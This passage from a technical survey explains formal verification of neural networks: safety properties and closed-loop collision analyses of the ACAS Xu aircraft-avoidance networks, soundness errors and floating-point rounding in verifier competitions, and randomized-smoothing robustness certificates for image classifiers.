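| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
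| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Broken |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advice is "strong left", even straight after "weak right" | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | If the last advice was "strong left" and the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

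Reluplex ran 171 checks. It completed 130 proofs, found 36 violations and ran out of time on five. The completed checks took about ten days of computing time. A timeout is not evidence for or against a property. The check of property 7 timed out, so it did not show whether the network tested ever advises a strong turn when the other aircraft is far above or below.

Property 2 requires that when an intruder is more than ten miles away and flying very slowly, "clear of conflict" should not have the worst score of the five options. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which was a turn in all 36. That may well be right, since advice that keeps changing is itself dangerous. But the property was written as a requirement, and it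 stopped being treated as one after the networks failed it. Reluplex can show that a network violates its specification, but people have to decide which of the two is wrong.

For property 8, Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already given some evidence of the discrepancy, and the team planned to remove it by retraining the network.

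### From correct advice to a safe flight

Property 3 offers less protection against head-on collisions than its description suggests. It applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet ahead and flying towards the aircraft at 960 feet per second or more, while the aircraft itself is flying at 980 or more. The gap closes at 1,940 feet per second or faster, so the two will meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn would move the aircraft less than 30 feet sideways in that time. If both are at the same altitude, they will collide even if the network satisfies property 3.

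Avoiding a collision takes a sequence of good advice that starts early enough, so Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. Every second, the inputs come from the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and the previous advice helps determine which of the 45 networks to run. The network's output sets the turn for the next second, which changes the inputs that follow. They asked whether aircraft following this advice could start out of the system's range, more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, and end up in a near mid-air collision.

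The analysis makes the problem as easy as possible for the system by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft obeys every instruction exactly and at once. Real conditions are much harder, so a proof of safety under these assumptions would be limited evidence that a real system is safe. But any failure is stronger evidence against the system, because it can't be blamed on a noisy sensor or a slow response.

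Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They first considered a version of the system that rounds positions to the nearest 500 feet or so, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees before running a network. Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so they could run the networks on them instead of reasoning about the ReLUs. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speeds, heading, last advice and whether the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other.

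For each group, the program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last turn. It then runs the networks on those earlier situations and keeps only those in which the system would have advised that turn. It repeats this one second further back each time. If no earlier situations are left, the system cannot reach that group of collisions. If the search gets back to a point where the aircraft are out of range, it has found a complete path to a collision in the rounded system. The researchers then replay the path without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they make the rounding finer and search again.

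The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, an aircraft flying at 140 feet per second met an intruder flying at 1,113. The system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but the two aircraft still came within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

In a case that worried them more, an intruder was overtaking from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the aircraft, at 114 feet per second, had already cleared its path. If neither had turned, they would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart. But the system advised a right turn and kept the aircraft turning right for almost a minute, through nearly 90 degrees, until it was 253 feet from the intruder. Designers usually evaluate collision avoidance systems by comparing the number of near mid-air collisions in simulation with and without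 the system, so a system that prevents many collisions but causes a few will do well.

A third collision, 159 seconds after the start, probably happened because of how the inputs represent direction. They give the intruder's direction as an angle from −180 to 180 degrees, and both extremes mean "directly behind". When the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, the input jumped from one extreme to the other and the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one.

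### What random simulation would have found

Bak and Tran also looked for collisions by random simulation, under the same ideal assumptions. They ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number used in an early evaluation of the networks, and repeated each batch a hundred times. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 unsafe encounters on average, or about one in 88,000. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was only 0.07 per batch. A team that ran a single batch with a changing altitude difference would have had a 93 per cent chance of seeing no collisions.

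By the rule of three, such a collision-free result would have shown only that the collision rate was probably below about two per million encounters. The random runs were also misleading about which speeds were dangerous. In 150 million encounters at equal altitude, every collision involved an intruder flying faster than 927 feet per second and an aircraft flying slower than 453. The backward search found collisions with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second and with an aircraft flying at 882.

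These figures do not estimate how often the prototype would have failed in the air, because Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole operating range, while real traffic is concentrated in a small part of it. A drone flying at 114 feet per second, for example, will seldom have a jet approaching from behind. Julian and colleagues simulated more varied encounters with sensor noise, and their final networks had 45 units per layer, while those in this analysis had 50. The collisions are still a strong reason to reject any claim that the prototype was safe throughout its operating range, which a certificate would have had to cover.

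### A proof for fast aircraft

Because many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, to 250 feet and 50 feet per second, the search covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. Allowing speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second again produced a collision in the original system.

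The proof covers only speeds of about 680 to 820 miles per hour, which are faster than airliners normally cruise, and only the version of the network that rounds its inputs. A manufacturer could build that version. Bak and Tran think it might appeal to certifiers because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table and the method works for a network of any size or design. The analysis also checks positions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the entire 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. The method could be extended to continuous time, but the published proof does not do this.

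Proving safety is much easier when the speeds are fixed. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer proved closed-loop safety for a simpler set of networks, with the two aircraft at 200 and 185 feet per second. Their proof took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran used the same speeds, applied their own method to the larger ACAS Xu networks with rounded inputs, and finished the proof in about a minute.

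### Deriving the network's specification from the physics

The properties in the Reluplex study described what engineers thought a good network should do. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, instead derive the property from a proof about the vehicle's motion. They start with a control envelope, which is a set of permitted actions for each situation, and a proof that any controller that stays within it will be safe for as long as it runs. The proof is written in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving statements about programs that control physical motion, including motion described by differential equations.

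They illustrate the idea with a car that follows another car. Let *g* be the gap in metres and *v* the speed at which it is closing, and suppose that full braking reduces *v* by *B* metres per second every second. The car needs *v*²/(2*B*) metres to stop closing the gap, so it can avoid a crash as long as

*g* > *v*²/(2*B*).

Full braking always preserves this condition, so the envelope always permits it. The envelope permits any other action only if the condition will still hold when the controller makes its next decision, *T* seconds later. Holding the same speed uses up *vT* metres, so it requires *g* − *vT* > *v*²/(2*B*). If the gap is closing at 20 metres per second, *B* is 5 metres per second squared and *T* is one second, the car may hold its speed only if the gap exceeds 60 metres. Below that it must slow down, and at 40 metres even full braking would use up the whole gap.

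An invariant is a condition that every permitted action preserves. It reduces checking an endless sequence of decisions to checking whether any input satisfies the invariant but leads the network to choose an action outside the envelope. If no such input exists, the safety proof for the envelope also applies to the network, however long the trip. Reluplex and similar tools cannot check this directly because they accept only linear conditions, and the conditions here include *v*². Teuber and colleagues built a program that replaces the curves with straight-line approximations, passes the result to an existing verifier, and then checks any apparent counterexample against the exact formula.

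Teuber and colleagues applied it to a related set of prototype networks, which advise an aircraft to climb or descend rather than turn. An earlier team had proved an envelope safe for this problem. For intruders in level flight, and setting aside the advice "clear of conflict", they examined eight networks, one for each previous advisory. They proved two safe with no time limit, those for "do not climb" and "do not descend". The other six were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of failure. In one example, the network advised a descent after the aircraft had been told to climb. Six seconds later there was a near mid-air collision that better advice could have prevented. When the intruder was itself climbing or descending, even the two networks proved safe for level flight had counterexamples.

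If engineers have a list of every region where a controller fails, they can retrain the controller or hand control to a backup in those regions. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) later applied the theorem prover for differential dynamic logic to a neural network that drives a car.

### Closed-loop verification in 2026

Most closed-loop tools work forwards from a range of initial situations, calculating a region that is certain to contain every situation the system could reach within a limited period. If that region never touches a forbidden zone, the system is safe for that period. Errors build up because each step of the calculation has to allow for the uncertainty left by the last one.

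*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition of an annual friendly competition for these tools, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. All four proved that a car with cruise control run by a neural network would keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front began to slow down. Two proved that a small drone would reach its target height and stay there during a five-second test. One took 33 seconds of computing and the other almost an hour.

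One of the problems is a version of the climb-and-descend system with smaller networks. It covers ten seconds of flight, and the starting difference in altitude varies by only four feet. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder. Two tools analysed four initial rates of descent, each with two assumptions about how the aircraft responds to the advice. Both tools proved three of the eight combinations safe and showed that the other five broke the rule, taking less than half a second for each combination. Breaking the rule does not mean colliding, because the rule concerns altitude alone and the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting when the test ends.

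The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although one had become several times faster on some of them. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons. A spacecraft docking problem, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft, remained unsolved. One of the tools could prove safety only after halving the range of starting speeds.

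## Errors in the programs that verify neural networks

Every proof about the collision-avoidance networks came from a program, which can itself have faults. Verifiers newer than Reluplex are much faster, and ordinary engineers can now run them. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows users of the company's engineering software how to check ACAS Xu networks with α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier of recent years. When a verifier returns "proved", an engineer usually has no independent way to check the result.

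### Bounding and splitting

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best verifiers were converging on one method, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound. In bound propagation, the tool works through the network layer by layer and calculates limits on each unit's value that hold for every permitted input. If the limits on the final output rule out a violation, the property holds. If they are too loose to settle the question, the tool uses branch and bound, splitting the problem into parts and calculating tighter limits for each.

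The simplest limits are intervals, which record only the lowest and highest value of each unit. The two-unit network from the Reluplex example outputs ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1. Intervals give an upper limit of 2 on this output, and splitting at zero lowers the limit to the true maximum of 1.

Today's tools can often avoid the split by using straight lines instead of fixed numbers as limits. When *x* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines cancels *x* and gives an upper limit of exactly 1 for the sum.

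For the lower limit, the tool can use any line α*z* with α between 0 and 1, because such a line never rises above ReLU(*z*). If it uses α = 1 for the first unit and α = 0 for the second, the lower limit on the output is *x*, which can be as low as −1. If it uses the same α for both, *x* cancels and the limit is 0, the true minimum. α,β-CROWN, whose α refers to these slopes, adjusts them automatically to make the limits as tight as it can.

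Straight-line bounds are not always tight enough. Over the same range, ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5) rises from 0 to 0.5 and then stays level. Interval bounds put its maximum at 1, and the best straight lines lower that only to 0.75. A tool that had to prove the output never exceeds 0.6 would therefore have to split. After one split at zero, the lines give the exact maximum, 0.5.

In a large network, the tool may have to split many times, and each round can double the number of parts. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of including each split's condition ("this unit is active") in the calculation of the limits. The tool runs on graphics processors, which can work on many parts at once. The general problem is still NP-complete, so every verifier has a time limit and sometimes stops without an answer.

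### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. The verifier α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues. The verifier won again in July 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). On the main track, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

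The problems in both years included these:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototype | 13,000 | The ten properties from the Reluplex study |
| Classifier of sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | Reworded versions of a sentence get the same label |
| Estimator of the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays stable, or moves in the right direction, as sensor readings change |
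| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of one brightness level in every pixel |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

Verification has become much faster since Reluplex, whose checks of the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days. The competition allows 116 seconds for each check.

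The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, since a property that lets one pixel vary is far easier to prove than one that lets them all vary. Researchers also tailor many of the networks to the tools. The α,β-CROWN team made its vision transformers shallow and narrow, and these networks classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It left 2,994 unresolved, including 14 per cent of those about one network, even though the training method was meant to produce provably robust networks.

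None of these problems comes close to verifying a chatbot. For the sentence classifier, a separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes 30 of those numbers as input. The proof also doesn't cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside the chosen range.

### A perfect score that was wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such test for a bare "proved" verdict. VNN-COMP's organisers therefore require a tool that reports a violation to supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, any tool that answered "proved" was wrong. If no tool finds a valid one, "proved" normally counts as correct.

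In 2023 this rule let through a whole set of false claims, at least for a time. The α,β-CROWN team had contributed problems about vision transformers, and the rival tool Marabou, Reluplex's successor, reported that it had proved all of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) says the result was later found to be unsound because of faults in how Marabou used an external solver. No competitor had found a counterexample to any of the problems. To make the set harder, the α,β-CROWN team had removed images for which a standard attack could find one, which also removed the cases most likely to expose a false proof.

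Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to catch such errors by planting counterexamples in advance. They pick a point close to a training example and train the network to give a wrong answer there, while also training it to resist attacks everywhere else nearby. This resistance matters because most verifiers search quickly for counterexamples before they attempt a proof. If that search succeeded, the proof procedure being tested would never run.

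The two training goals conflict. A network that is confidently wrong at the planted point leads attacks to that point, so the team made the wrong answer win by only a small margin. Training against the latest attack also tended to undo resistance to earlier ones, so the team trained against attacks from several recent rounds. After training, it discarded any planted counterexample that a stronger attack could find. It also included ordinary examples with no planted counterexample, so that developers could not assume every problem had one.

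The benchmark contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in the established tools α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Keyi Shen and Huan Zhang, who helped make the benchmark, also worked on α,β-CROWN. A tool that passes could still have bugs in features these networks do not use.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

A verifier with no bugs can still be wrong about the network that people run, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of operations. The usual 64-bit format, double precision, holds 53 binary digits. The number 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54, so a computer can round it down to 2⁵³, and subtracting 2⁵³ then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts 2⁵³ first and adds the 1 afterwards, it gets the exact answer, 1.

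Each unit in a network often adds up hundreds of products. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs handled together. It can also vary between runs on parallel hardware. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its limits always contain the output that the ideal network would give in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network could give on the machine where it runs.

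Verifiers that account for rounding usually aim at the first kind of soundness. Szász and colleagues proved that this does not guarantee the second kind, practical soundness, because bounds computed by adding numbers in one order can exclude a result produced by adding them in another. Verifying in exact arithmetic would help only if the deployed network also used it. None of the verifiers they tested was practically sound.

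In 2022, Jiankai Jin and colleagues showed that rounding can also invalidate robustness certificates, which guarantee that a classifier's answer won't change within a certain distance of an input, called the certified radius. They found inputs inside this radius that changed the answer, even for simple linear classifiers whose radius is exact in theory.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

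This problem arose in the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found that some inputs violated a property on the machine where a tool had found them but not on the machine that checked the results. They published two sets of scores. The first counted a counterexample only if it violated the property, with no tolerance, when the organisers ran it. The second also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to one millionth.

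The table gives the number of incorrect results on the main track for the seven tools that competed in 2025, with the 2026 figures for comparison. The organisers' count also includes missing counterexamples, where a tool reports a violation without giving an input that demonstrates it, so not every error is a false proof.

| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, small tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
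| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

The tolerance for near-miss counterexamples added 433 errors. For each tool, the rise in errors equals the fall in proofs that the organisers accepted, so all 433 were "proved" verdicts overturned by a near-miss counterexample. Some of those proofs may have been right. If a tool proves that an output stays below 5, an input that produces 4.9999995 does not refute the proof, but the same input might produce slightly more than 5 on another machine.

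SobolBox is a special case because it does not prove anything. It samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and answers "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer openly describes this method as "high-confidence but unsound". The contest's scoring can reward this approach. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer scores zero, so guessing "proved" gains points on average whenever the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 16. That risk may be tolerable in a contest, but it is too high for certifying an aircraft.

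The organisers changed the rule for 2026, so a counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and one fixed version of the software calculates its output. If that output misses a violation by no more than one ten-thousandth, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the near miss no longer counts against a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so the rule makes borderline verdicts repeatable without showing which are right.

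The 2026 error counts are hard to compare with earlier ones because the problems and rules had changed. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT. If that is accurate, its rise from 5 errors to 94 came from the new problems and rules rather than new bugs. Agate, a newcomer, had 955 incorrect results. Its developer attributes its poor performance partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

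The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months. Its score was within 3 per cent of α,β-CROWN's. The absence of recorded errors on 3,373 problems is good evidence that Vibecheck gives correct results on similar problems, but it does not prove that the program is sound.

### Checkable proofs and verified certifiers

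One remedy is to have the verifier produce a proof certificate that a separate program can check. To prove that the two-unit network's output never reaches 1.1, the certificate would list two cases, *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0, and show that a violation in either would require 1.1 ≤ 1. The checker needs only to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right, so it can be far simpler than the verifier, which leaves people with less code to trust.

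Researchers have built proof-producing verifiers since at least 2022, but Zhou and colleagues point out that each is tied to a particular tool and cannot test the others. The competition's organisers named mandatory proofs as a long-term goal in both 2025 and 2026. A certificate must cover every part into which the verifier split the problem, so certificates for hard problems can be very long. A certificate that describes the network in exact arithmetic also does not account for differences between that ideal network and the deployed one.

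Another remedy is to prove that the certifying program is correct. This is practical for a simple method based on a Lipschitz constant, a number *L* that limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. To certify that no input change up to a distance ε can alter the answer, the program checks that the correct class leads the next class by more than *L*ε. For example, if the lead is 3 and *L* is 10, moving the input by a distance *d* can reduce the lead by at most 10*d*, so no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the answer.

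Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier of this type that calculates with exact fractions. It still issued false certificates, because the networks it certified run in rounded arithmetic. The first counterexamples changed the input by between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too little to matter in practice. At the distances people would normally certify, a search found no counterexamples for three ordinarily trained image classifiers. Rounding errors in such networks are tiny, and most certificates have enough margin to absorb them.

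A dishonest supplier could remove that safety margin. When Murray altered the weights of the three networks to magnify rounding errors, the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy and the certifier still approved them. A buyer who looked only at the test scores and certificates would have had little reason for suspicion. The search then refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for the handwritten digits. It refuted 2.5 and 7.9 per cent for the other two networks, and the true shares may be higher because the search is incomplete.

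### Allowing for rounding, or changing the arithmetic

Murray's own solution is to require a larger lead, one that exceeds *L*ε plus an allowance for the largest change that rounding could cause in the result, at the certified input or anywhere within ε of it. The new certifier takes milliseconds per input and rejected every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted. It also rejected a few valid certificates, and more on a set of small colour photographs, where measuring the network in higher precision recovered most of those lost.

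The method covers only fully connected networks with simple activation functions such as ReLU, and it assumes the hardware follows the standard rounding rules. Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the experiments used a separate Python certifier that nobody has formally verified.

Some general verifiers also account for rounding. PyRAT's developers claimed "floating-point soundness" in 2025, and in 2026 they specified that this applies to calculations on an ordinary processor, though PyRAT can also use a graphics processor for large networks. Szász and colleagues think that practical soundness will require strong assumptions about the machine. If a deployed network always adds in the same known order, with known precision and rounding, bound propagation that follows the same order is sound. If the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for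 the worst order, and they suspect that finding that order is NP-hard.

Engineers can avoid much of this by replacing floating-point arithmetic with fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a whole multiple of some small step, such as 1/1,024. Adding such numbers is exact as long as the total fits in the available range, so the order of addition makes no difference, and the error from rounding a product is never more than one step. Szász and colleagues mention this as a route to practically sound verification. However, fixed-point numbers cover a narrower range of values, which can reduce accuracy or make sums overflow. Converting a trained network to fixed-point also changes its weights slightly, so a proof about the original no longer applies and the manufacturer has to verify the converted network.

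## Robustness certificates for image classifiers

The verifiers that compete in VNN-COMP analyze a network's weights, which gets harder as the network grows. Randomized smoothing produces robustness certificates without examining the weights, so it works on a classifier of any size or design. It repeatedly adds random noise to the input and measures how often the network's answer changes. Others had already proposed the idea with looser guarantees. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved exactly how much protection the noise gives.

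### A vote among noisy copies

Suppose the lift maker's camera takes colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and a network labels each one "occupied" or "clear". To smooth this network, the maker copies a picture many times, adds fresh random noise to every colour value in every copy, and has the network label them all. The smoothed classifier outputs the label the network gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

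If someone alters the picture slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves slightly too. The new cloud overlaps most of the old one, so the vote cannot change much. Let *pA* be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the leading label, and *pB* the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed answer stays the same for every picture closer to the original than

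*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

The distance is Euclidean, which means squaring the change in each colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Φ(*z*) is the share of the area under a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its centre, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99 per cent of the area lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the centre.

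The formula comes from a worst case in which an adversary can design the network as well as alter the picture. The network must still label 99 per cent of the original cloud "occupied", but the adversary can have it label the other 1 per cent "clear". The adversary's best choice is pictures that are rare in the original cloud but common in the moved one, which are those furthest out in the direction of the move. The worst possible network therefore has a flat boundary across that direction, with "occupied" on the near side and "clear" beyond it.

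The boundary must be 2.33σ from the original picture for 1 per cent of the original cloud to lie beyond it. After the cloud moves a distance *d* towards the boundary, the network still labels a share Φ(2.33 − *d*/σ) of it "occupied". That share stays above half until *d* reaches 2.33σ, when the centre of the cloud is on the boundary. No other network that meets the condition can do worse, so the guarantee holds for the real network, whatever its weights. With two labels, *pB* is 1 − *pA* and the formula simplifies to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*pA*). If σ is 0.5 and *pA* is 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16.

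Cohen and colleagues also proved that no stronger guarantee can be derived from the vote alone, because for any longer alteration, the smoothed answer of some network with the same vote would change.

### The size of a certified radius

A radius of 1.16 is small. The lift's picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by *c* moves the picture a distance of *c*√3,072, or about 55*c*. Brightening the whole picture by 2.1 per cent of the full range, roughly five of the 255 brightness steps, therefore moves it to the edge of the radius. Turning a single pixel from black to white moves it √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the radius.

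When a change is spread evenly across a picture, the same radius allows less change per pixel in a larger picture. Researchers usually test on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Brightening one of those by a single step out of 255, the smallest uniform change an ordinary image file can record, covers a distance of 1.52. Almost any network would give the same answer after that change, but a certificate of radius 1 does not guarantee it. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures partly compensate for this by staying recognisable under heavier noise, so the maker can raise σ and with it the radius.

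### The part played by chance

Nobody can calculate *pA* exactly for a real network, so the maker has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100 noisy copies of the image to find the likely top class, then on another 100,000 to measure how often the network chose that class. Their program then calculated a lower bound on *pA* that had at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being too high, and used one minus that bound for *pB*. If the bound was not above half, the program abstained.

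If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies come out "occupied", this caution reduces the radius only from 1.163 to 1.145. If the maker had used 1,000 copies and 990 had come out "occupied", the radius would be about 0.99. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies supports a radius of only 3.8σ, because no finite sample can show that *pA* is exactly 1. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses this method, with 10,000 copies and the same 0.1 per cent.

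A smoothing certificate is therefore a statistical claim, unlike the deterministic bounds that verifiers calculate, and rounding errors can affect both. A maker who issues 10,000 certificates should allow for up to ten that overstate the classifier's robustness. The underlying theorems are more certain. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which extends the method beyond a single fixed noise level, includes proofs formalised in the proof-checking language Lean.

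The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a maker who certifies the vote but installs the bare network to save time has no guarantee. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, but getting an answer by voting over 100 copies took only 0.15 seconds. With so few copies, though, an attacker can push the vote close enough to a tie that the classifier abstains, even inside the certified radius. A lift can keep its door open when the classifier abstains, but a car at speed may have no equally safe default.

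### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy at a given radius, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate at least that large. Heavier noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the picture, so accuracy on unaltered images falls.

The best recent results come from removing the noise from the copies before the network classifies them. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues do this in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images from noise. Such a model sometimes restores the wrong details, so they trained the classifier on the most misleading restorations they could find. The certificate is still valid because the theorem treats the denoiser and the classifier as one network. The table gives certified accuracy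 on ImageNet, with the same classifier's accuracy on unaltered photographs in brackets.

| Certified radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

This is a large improvement in six years, although the 2025 figures rest on only 100 photographs. Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of error of nearly 14 percentage points for that many cases. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used to test voting defences against poisoning, the same method reached 62.8 per cent at radius 0.5 and 46.6 per cent at radius 1.0. For chest X-rays, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 61.9 per cent at 0.5 and 41.4 per cent at 1.0.

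*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales a deterministic alternative to networks of one to two billion parameters. No layer in these networks can increase the distance between two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 by design, and the certified radius can be calculated from the gap between the top two class scores without sampling. The best ImageNet network reached 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. Another, trained for a radius of 1.0, reached 22.4 per cent at that radius but classified only 41.0 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, so a deterministic guarantee still means much lower accuracy.

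Smoothing with a denoiser can take much longer than plain smoothing. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that certifying one ImageNet photograph takes 3 minutes with plain smoothing and 26 to 36 minutes with two methods that use diffusion models. These times are tolerable in a laboratory but too long for certifying each picture as a camera takes it.

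The same paper also offers a faster classifier and reports 78.2 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, compared with 62.8 per cent from smoothing. But its theorem requires an upper limit on how fast the output of part of the network can change near each image, and the researchers estimated that limit instead of proving it. If the estimate is too low, the stated radius is too large. The 78.2 per cent figure may be a fair prediction of robustness, but it should not count as certified accuracy.

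### Certified and wrong

Some researchers think that even sound certificates invite too much trust. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate gives a minimum distance to the nearest input that would get a different answer, but it doesn't show that the current answer is right. They describe a classifier that gives the same label with probability 0.75 whatever the picture. With σ at 0.5, the smoothing formula would give it a certified radius of 0.34 on every picture, so in the lift its answer of "clear" could be certified even with a child's arm in the doorway.

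A test of certified accuracy would reveal the problem with that classifier, because wrong answers score zero regardless of their radius. But the test needs correct labels, which are unavailable once the lift is in service and has only the classifier's answer and its radius.

A manipulated image can also receive a certificate, even when its label is wrong. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) shows an altered photograph that still looks natural. A smoothed classifier mislabelled it and certified the wrong label to a radius of 0.24, compared with only 0.13 for the original photograph. The certificate was true because nearby images got the same wrong label, and the alteration was larger than the certified radius.

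There is some evidence that wrong answers on ordinary inputs tend to have small certificates, which could help a monitor flag them. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which vision models were more often right on inputs where they were robust. Cullen and colleagues accept that manipulated inputs may tend to have smaller certificates, but call this a heuristic with no theory behind it. An attacker can break the pattern. With σ at 0.5, the manipulated CIFAR-10 images that Ghiasi and colleagues made had an average radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the manipulated images had the smaller average, 0.38 against 0.61. A monitor that accepted answers with large radii would therefore have failed on CIFAR-10 but worked on ImageNet.

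Publishing the certified radius may do harm. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) found that certificates can help an attacker produce better adversarial examples, and Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people trusted with access to the model.

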